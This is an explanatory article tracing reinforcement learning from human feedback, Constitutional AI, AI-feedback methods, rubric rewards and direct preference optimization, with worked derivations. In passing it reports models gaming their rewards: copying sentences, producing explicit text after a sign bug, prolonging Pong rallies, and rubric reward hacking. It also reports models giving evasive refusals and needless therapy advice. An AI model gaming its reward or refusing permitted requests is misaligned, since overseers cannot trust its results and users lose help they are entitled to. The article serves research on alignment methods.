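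The scale of the experiments grew quickly.

| Paper | Task | Human judgements | Largest policy | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots, Atari games | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Not a language model | TRPO and A2C, two older algorithms |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing stories, summaries | 5,000 for a style, 60,000 for summaries | 774 million parameters | PPO |
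| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 | 6.7 billion | PPO |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers' instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 175 billion | PPO |
| Bai and colleagues | Open-ended conversation | About 162,000 | 52 billion | PPO |

Learning from preferences predates the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who cite work on human ratings and rankings going back to 2011. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Akrour's team had worked on small problems, with rewards built from hand-coded features, and Wilson's had used simulated judges. Christiano's team replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks, collected comparisons from real people, and worked on robots with dozens of moving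 parts.

A judge watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. Meanwhile, the agent continued to train on the latest version of the reward model. After 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

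In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement after the researchers made 900 comparisons between clips of its behavior, which took them less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward formula for a backflip, and it isn't clear how to write one. Because the researchers judged the clips themselves, this part of the study does not show that outsiders could teach new behaviors as easily.

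They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected all of them at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) needed the Bradley-Terry model, or an equivalent, and recent algorithms for deep reinforcement learning. It may not have needed Akrour's and Wilson's papers. The paper describes using them, but the basic idea is simple enough that a team with the same tools might have found it alone. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) followed up by combining comparisons with demonstrations, but the main line of research moved on to language.

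Ziegler and colleagues assembled the language version in 2019 from four existing parts. Human comparisons and the reward model came from the 2017 paper, which shared three authors with the 2019 work. The KL penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues' work on music and dialogue. The other two parts were PPO and GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. One change was to let labellers choose the best of four outputs, which spread the time spent reading a prompt over more options.

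For simple matters of style, this worked with little data. After 5,000 judgements, labellers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 judgements, because the policy became what the paper calls a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, but they preferred the first three sentences of the text to both.

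When the researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. But they concluded that the labellers had not judged quality as the researchers had intended, perhaps because copying is quick to check and a copied sentence is usually true.

A programming error in the same project shows that the procedure optimises for whatever the reward favours, even if nobody intended it. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards text that labellers rated lowest while keeping it fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

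Ziegler's team needed a capable pretrained model for this step, and they took their reward learning directly from the 2017 paper. Someone else would probably have taken the step if they hadn't. In the same year as Ziegler's work, Florian Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning, using ratings of 2,500 news summaries rather than comparisons.

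### Repairing the labels

To fix the problem with the labellers, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements in large batches. Ziegler's team had recommended this because collecting them while training the policy had made poor labelling hard to catch. Stiennon's team also gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The agreement rate reached 77%, slightly above the 73% among the researchers themselves.

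"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained larger models than earlier work had used, starting from models that already imitated the summaries people wrote of their own Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The models trained on feedback also summarized news articles well, without being fine-tuned on them.

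Some of this gain came from length, since longer summaries can cover more. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and its imitation-only counterpart. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for the imitation model. The experiment therefore shows that careful human data plus RLHF beats imitating ordinary Reddit users, but not how much of the advantage would remain if the imitation model had learned from equally careful data.

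This is the clearest case of cumulative building among the five papers. The 2020 project adopted a working method and corrected a specific fault reported in the earlier paper, and it probably would not have had this design without that earlier failure. But six people, including Ziegler, Stiennon and Christiano, co-wrote both papers, so the scheme that Jurgens and colleagues used could count the citation as a continuation of the authors' own work. Much of what the 2020 project took from its predecessor may have come through conversation and shared code.

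### Instructions and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the same procedure but widened the task from summaries to whatever customers asked for. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained the reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000, and ran PPO on another 31,000 that needed no labels.

The larger scale required some changes. A ranking could cover up to nine answers, which produce 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, memorising the examples instead of learning a general pattern. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt in one training step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

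Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest model with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Labellers also preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, which suggested that the method could improve a model with much less computation than increasing its size would take.

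The cost was the alignment tax on benchmark scores. The team tried a larger $\beta$ to keep the policy closer to the reference model. This reduced the reward considerably, and two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. Mixing text prediction back in, which adds a third term to the objective, worked better:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of the text prediction term. With this term, the model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues considered the tax important because it would give developers a reason to prefer more capable but less aligned models.

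InstructGPT's method depended heavily on the summarisation project. The InstructGPT paper repeatedly describes its method as following Stiennon and colleagues, and four of its authors had worked on the summarisation paper. But human judgements could shape an assistant without this line of papers. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period, learned from absolute ratings through supervised training, without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

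### A second laboratory

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, published their paper a month after InstructGPT. They also followed the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, and they describe InstructGPT as a recent paper similar to their own, so their work could evidently have gone ahead without it. Of the five papers, each therefore builds on the one before only up to 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues published the paper that InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues each built on separately.

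Their main addition was to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did worse than chance on the other, so the two goals conflicted. Refusing is an easy way to be harmless, and some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly corrected this by including more requests for help in training.

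They also gave crowdworkers new policies roughly every week and used the resulting comparisons to train the next reward model. To check that the benefit didn't just come from more data, they compared two datasets of equal size. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included conversations with the newer models.

Bai and colleagues' results on the alignment tax differed from OpenAI's. Smaller models lost ability after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most benchmarks without worked examples and stayed about the same with them. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus", and achieved it without mixing text prediction into the training. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since HellaSwag is the only benchmark that both teams name among their main results. Nearly all the preference comparisons used for training also involved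 outputs from models with 52 billion parameters, which may have put small models at a disadvantage.

The bonus was also modest. With a good prompt, a model without RLHF did slightly better on programming problems than the RLHF version, so at least some of the gain probably came from following instructions rather than from new ability. Bai and colleagues raised the same question about RLHF in general. For much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and they conjectured that in this range training might only be concentrating the model on behaviors it already had.

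Anthropic's paper partly replicates OpenAI's central result. Anthropic collected its own data and also found that people preferred models trained this way. The replication isn't fully independent, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the paper after working on the 2017 and 2019 papers, and both companies had an interest in the method's success.

### What the authors said they wanted

All five papers state a safety aim, and most also mention usefulness. Christiano and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning to work on real tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and they connected this with concerns about AI systems pursuing objectives that differ from human values. Ziegler and colleagues called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For safety, they wanted people and models to communicate in ordinary language, which several proposals for supervising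 more advanced AI would require.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they mainly wanted to align algorithms with their designers' preferences. They chose summarization as a task they could make progress on soon. They expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and warned that the same techniques could train a model to manipulate people.

Bai and colleagues wanted assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless. They argued that such models would be more user-friendly and easier to deploy, and even described aligned behavior as "just another capability". On that view, a result isn't alignment progress just because its authors were aiming for that.

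Published aims are weak evidence of motive, since researchers choose how to present their work and a company can have several reasons for funding it. Still, the safety aims appear in the earliest papers, before there was a chatbot to sell, so they can't simply be a later justification for a successful product. Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as part of a long-term programme to align AI with human intentions, and preferred to test methods on existing models even though this didn't address the problems of superhuman systems. In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies already routinely fine-tuned models on human data, but distinguished this from alignment research because its purpose was good performance on the companies' own uses.

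## Constitutional AI and feedback from models

RLHF depends on people comparing tens of thousands of answers. Eight months after Anthropic's first RLHF paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make the comparisons about harm. The model applied short principles written by people, 16 for each of the method's two stages. The researchers called these principles a constitution, partly to stress that every developer of an assistant chooses principles to govern it, even if nobody writes them down.

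### One request through both stages

The first stage begins with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. A fixed instruction then prompts the same model to list how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It answers that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second instruction prompts it to rewrite the original answer, and the new version advises against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble.

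The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each request, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, without the critiques and principles, so that it learned to give the better answer immediately. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the new model answers each request twice. Suppose one answer to the wifi request only refuses, while the other explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives a multiple-choice question containing the request, both answers and a principle. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

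The label is the probability that the feedback model gives to each option. If it gives the second answer 0.8, the reward model minimises

$$-0.8 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the second answer's reward minus the first's. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, which means a gap of 1.39. An all-or-nothing label would always favour a wider gap, and Bai and colleagues found that such labels worked much worse. When they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, it was nearly always close to certain. They then limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no single label called for a gap of more than 0.41.

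If the reward model has learned to favour explanations over bare refusals, reinforcement learning will make the policy respond to the wifi request with an explanation more often.

### What the method kept and what it changed

Most of the second stage is ordinary RLHF. It keeps the comparisons, the reward model and the penalised objective, and the team used the same training settings as in its earlier work. People still made the 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness used to train the reward model, while a model made the 182,831 comparisons on harm. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated the rest. The work clearly builds on what came before, although mostly on Anthropic's own data and equipment.

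The new parts of Constitutional AI were the written principles, the use of a model to label harm, and the self-revision stage, though self-revision had close precedents. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, from June 2022, had already shown models using critiques to improve their answers, and Bai and colleagues described such methods as very similar to their own first stage.

It is unclear how much the critiques add. Large models' revisions were about as harmless when the models skipped the critique, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Later evidence also suggests that models are better at ranking answers than at explaining how to fix them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of AI self-improvement, reports that on the JETTS benchmark, model judges were competitive at ranking finished answers, but their critiques were ineffective at guiding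 revision.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers turned 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness into Elo scores. Models that had completed both stages were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels for both goals, with little loss of helpfulness. Models that had completed only the first stage were less helpful than either RLHF model and more harmful than the one trained for both goals.

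The constitutional models were almost never evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often given stock refusals to sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers as harmless. For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection.

That instruction makes the comparison with RLHF less fair. The RLHF model was trained on labels collected under the old instructions, so it was rewarded for refusals that the new evaluators marked down. Its harmlessness score even fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attributed to growing evasiveness, although it became steadily less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harmfulness. The experiment shows that a short list of principles could produce the behavior Anthropic wanted, but not that a model's labels are better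 than human labels collected under the same instructions.

Too much training caused a different fault. Some models became harsh or answered hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Correcting a similar fault in human labels could have meant collecting thousands of new ones.

Training on synthetic data may work less well for smaller models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites an attempt with Llama 3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, in which the additional synthetic data caused model collapse, a breakdown in quality from training on model-generated text.

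### Two reasons to use a model as the judge

Bai and colleagues gave four motives: using AI to help supervise AI, removing evasive answers, making the training goals easier to read, and avoiding a new round of labelling whenever the goals changed. On the first, if AI systems exceed human ability at some tasks, people will not be able to check all of their work, and a model might help. The researchers added that the supervising model must stay aligned and remain about as capable as the system it supervises.

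The Constitutional AI experiment mainly tested a solution to evasive answers and slow, costly labelling, which were already problems for any company selling an assistant. Crowdworkers could evaluate the result because they could recognise a harmful answer without help. Researchers have to start with some test of this kind, because they can't measure a supervisor's accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had the same limitation, since its main task, topic-based summarization, wasn't hard for people to judge. But in that project, a model pointed out flaws and a person still made the judgement. Constitutional AI removed the person from individual judgements about harm, which saves more labour but leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that developers might deploy systems that people had not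 thoroughly tested and observed.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that the 2022 paper had left out. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the most direct successor to that paper, they trained models at Google on the same tasks with human labels and with AI labels. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the 2022 paper's name for its second stage.

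Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's summaries 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. A bare refusal can count as harmless, so these ratings don't show that the safer answers were useful. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

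Lee and colleagues reuse the second stage of constitutional AI, along with Anthropic's published conversations, to test a claim that the first paper couldn't settle. But they drop the self-revision and the constitution. They prompt a model to choose the better answer, sometimes with detailed instructions like those that human labellers receive. The main motive also shifts towards cost, since they present the need for human labels as an obstacle to using RLHF at scale.

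In the main experiments, the labelling model was much larger than the policy, so the policy might just have been learning from a more capable model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. A common recipe was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The preference step often raised the model's win rate, as scored by a judge, by more than 10 percentage points. But skipping that step and fine-tuning the model on GPT-4's own answers worked as well or better for every base model they tried.

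Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in these recipes therefore came from using a better teacher in the second step than in the first. A better teacher is useful for making a small model more capable, but supervising a superhuman system would require a weaker judge to improve a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues cautioned against applying their result to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

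Lee and colleagues also tried a judge no stronger than the policy it was training. When the labelling model was the same size as the policy, evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In a test on helpful dialogue, the model used as the starting policy also scored each answer from 1 to 10. These scores served directly as the reward, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy 66% of the time. A model's judgements can therefore contain information that its ordinary answers don't use, at least on tasks like these.

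### Models that reason about written rules

In constitutional AI, the judge is given the principles, but the final model doesn't need them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) instead describes teaching the text of the company's safety rules to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The models learn to recall the relevant rule and reason about it when they receive a request. Such a model could identify the wifi request as one for help with unauthorised access, recall the policy on it and then draft its answer.

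A judge model also scores the answers against the rules, and that score becomes the reward. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, compares this step to RLHF with an AI in place of the human labellers. The paper *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that the method needed no human-written reasoning or answers. The models became harder to trick into breaking the rules and refused fewer legitimate requests.

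Like constitutional AI, the 2022 technique, OpenAI's method uses a written standard and an AI judge, but it is more a related method than a successor. Its main advance, having the model reason about the rules as it answers, came from reasoning models rather than from self-revision or pairwise labels.

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in an ad hoc way and said that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Anthropic (2023) later gathered views from the public and turned them into 75 principles, such as choosing the response that is "most fair and impartial". A judge can apply each of these principles to a pair of answers, as the second stage requires.

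*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, is very different. It mostly gives reasons instead of standalone principles, along with a few absolute prohibitions. It warns that a model may draw the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. A model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

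Anthropic writes that its current use of the new constitution grew out of constitutional AI. Claude still ranks possible responses, as in the second stage of the 2022 method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in which Claude rewrites answers with part of the constitution in view, much as in the first stage. But Claude also generates documents that teach later models what the constitution contains, which the 2022 method did not include. Much of the constitution's role in training is therefore new, as is its content.

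### Scoring answers against rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each training question in medicine and science. In one version, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. If a rubric had one of each, an answer that met the essential criterion and avoided the pitfall but missed the other two would earn 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

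A second version, which worked best, shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge used to give its score | Result on HealthBench |
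|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The simplest method, which is close to the direct scoring that Lee and colleagues used, gained about 8 points from the rubric alone. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added about 4 more. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. A constitution is also a fixed general list, but this result concerns expert questions and may not hold for harmlessness.

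Gunjal and colleagues present their method as an extension of verifiable rewards, and it reduces to verifiable rewards when there is a single criterion with an automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, likewise describes rubrics as a way to bring reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. This requires neither preference pairs nor a trained reward model.

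Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, nevertheless place constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and rubric rewards in one family. In their scheme, a constitution sets out criteria in advance, and a rubric adapts criteria to a particular request. This grouping is helpful, but similar methods can have separate origins. The work of Gunjal and colleagues is related to the 2022 technique mostly in spirit. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is much more closely related because it breaks Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving feedback that is too harsh, and uses AI feedback to set their initial weights.

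### Errors that the judge passes on

One objection to all these methods is that the judging model passes its own errors on to the model it trains. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, often described as "high-noise, low-bias", with AI feedback, which is "low-noise, high-bias".

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't correct a bias. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of 11 people will then be right about 92% of the time, and a larger group will do better still. If an AI judge always prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on more of its labels will only reinforce that error.

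Self-critique is especially vulnerable to shared errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and that a model can't supply knowledge it lacks by criticising itself. Evaluation can also miss shared errors. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to mark the HealthBench answers, so a policy could score higher by matching that judge's biases. Their gains on a multiple-choice science test are better evidence, because those questions have fixed answers. Rubrics don't remove the problem either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is about reward hacking in rubric-based training, where a policy learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

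One reply is that people make systematic errors too. Anthropic's earlier assistant learned to be evasive from human labels, and the written principles helped correct this. The judge also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. When Lee and colleagues had a model judge its own answers, human evaluators confirmed the improvement.

Developers can also limit the damage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends filtering out poor critiques, using different models as critics and adding external checks where they exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes work by Xia and colleagues that combines many AI labels with a little high-quality human data. It notes that many systems still use some human supervision for this purpose.

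These replies are convincing when the aim is to save labour, because people can check a sample of the judge's decisions and correct its bias. They are much weaker when the aim is to supervise work that people can't evaluate, because reliable human labels would be missing. Developers would then have to rely on external tests or on judges that make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data or each other's labels may well make the same ones.

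## Direct preference optimization

Constitutional AI replaced many of the people who compare answers, but kept the rest of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trained directly on the comparisons. It showed that, under certain assumptions, a single loss on preference pairs leads to the same best policy as RLHF. Developers can therefore train on a fixed set of pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning, without generating new answers during training.

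### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the penalised objective of RLHF. For a prompt $x$, let $\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive when the policy $\pi$ is more likely than the reference model to give it. The policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, \rho(y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into an equivalent problem, which is to minimise

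$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\rho(y) - r(x,y)/\beta\big].$$

Now define a new policy, which reweights the reference model's answers by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ and substituting it into the previous expression gives

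$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Ziegler and colleagues had already given this solution, but $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

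$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\rho^*(y)$ is the log-ratio with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi$.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\, \rho^*(y_w) - \beta\, \rho^*(y_l)\big).$$

Everything left in the formula comes from probabilities that a language model can compute. The final step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios:

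$$\Delta = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l).$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the other. The margin $\beta\Delta$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

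Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. In the example this factor is 0.43. For a pair with a margin of 3 it would be 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by a small margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

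They also proved that the substitution still allows any set of preferences that a reward model could express. Any reward function can take the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. In this sense, the policy also serves as the reward model.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first had GPT-2 continue film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. This let them measure the reward and the KL divergence exactly. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

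They then trained a model with 6 billion parameters on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

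"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" also tested DPO on dialogue, using Anthropic's published comparisons and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and using a reward model to select the best. A direct comparison with PPO wasn't possible because the publicly available PPO model tested did no better than the base model.

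These results showed that DPO worked on small models with almost no tuning, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites three later studies in which DPO often did worse than conventional RLHF.

### Where the derivation fails

The proof assumes that the policy can represent the ideal solution, that training finds it, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) weakened the last assumption in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They proved that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting finite reward function exists.

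However, that condition fails when one answer always wins, because the best fit then has an infinite gap between the rewards. The optimal policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. Such one-sided data is common. If 80% of people would prefer one answer but the dataset contains a single judgement, the recorded preference will be 100% one way or the other. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because its reward model never reaches infinite scores, and this imperfect fit keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

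Fixed data can also let the policy favor answers that nobody has judged. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and the judges have compared only A and B. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A 3%, B 1% and C 96%, even if C is terrible. In RLHF, the policy would start to produce C during training, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would apply.

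Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering the answers of every policy they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best policy. Online training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward model's score for C could still be wrong.

One remedy is to generate new pairs as the policy changes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes online DPO, in which the current policy generates both answers and a reward model ranks them. This method requires a separate reward model and repeated sampling, both of which DPO was meant to avoid.

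DPO can also make preferred answers less likely. In the worked example, the log-ratios were +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. If they were −1 and −4, the difference would still be 3 and the loss still 0.55, but the preferred answer would be only 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model. Cho and colleagues show that training can push the loss towards its minimum just by making the rejected answer ever less likely, and they observed this in a real language model. The lost probability moves to answers that don't appear in any pair.

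Developers have tried several fixes. Some add a supervised loss on the preferred answer, weighted by $\alpha$. At the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, this term affects the preferred answer at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term, and Cho and colleagues warn that it can pull the policy far from the reference model. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, but Cho and colleagues found that the rejected answer still dominated training. They propose replacing the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. This limits how much the loss can fall as the policy's probability for that answer approaches zero.

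### Four variants

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the loss formulas for DPO and several variants. Many differ only in how they use $\Delta$. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are among the best known, and each makes one main change.

**IPO** (identity preference optimization) changes the shape of the loss. Azar and colleagues use the square

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

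which sets a target for the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the pair in the worked example, with a gap of 3, has a loss of 4. A pair with a gap of 7 also has a loss of 4, and training would bring the two answers closer together. DPO would keep pushing them apart.

DPO's objective effectively rewards the log-odds that an answer wins a comparison, so raising the chance from 98% to 99% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO's squared loss comes from an objective that rewards the probability itself, which can't exceed 100%. Azar and colleagues tested both methods on problems with only three or four possible answers. When one answer won every comparison, DPO always ended up giving that answer, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. They left experiments with language models to later work.

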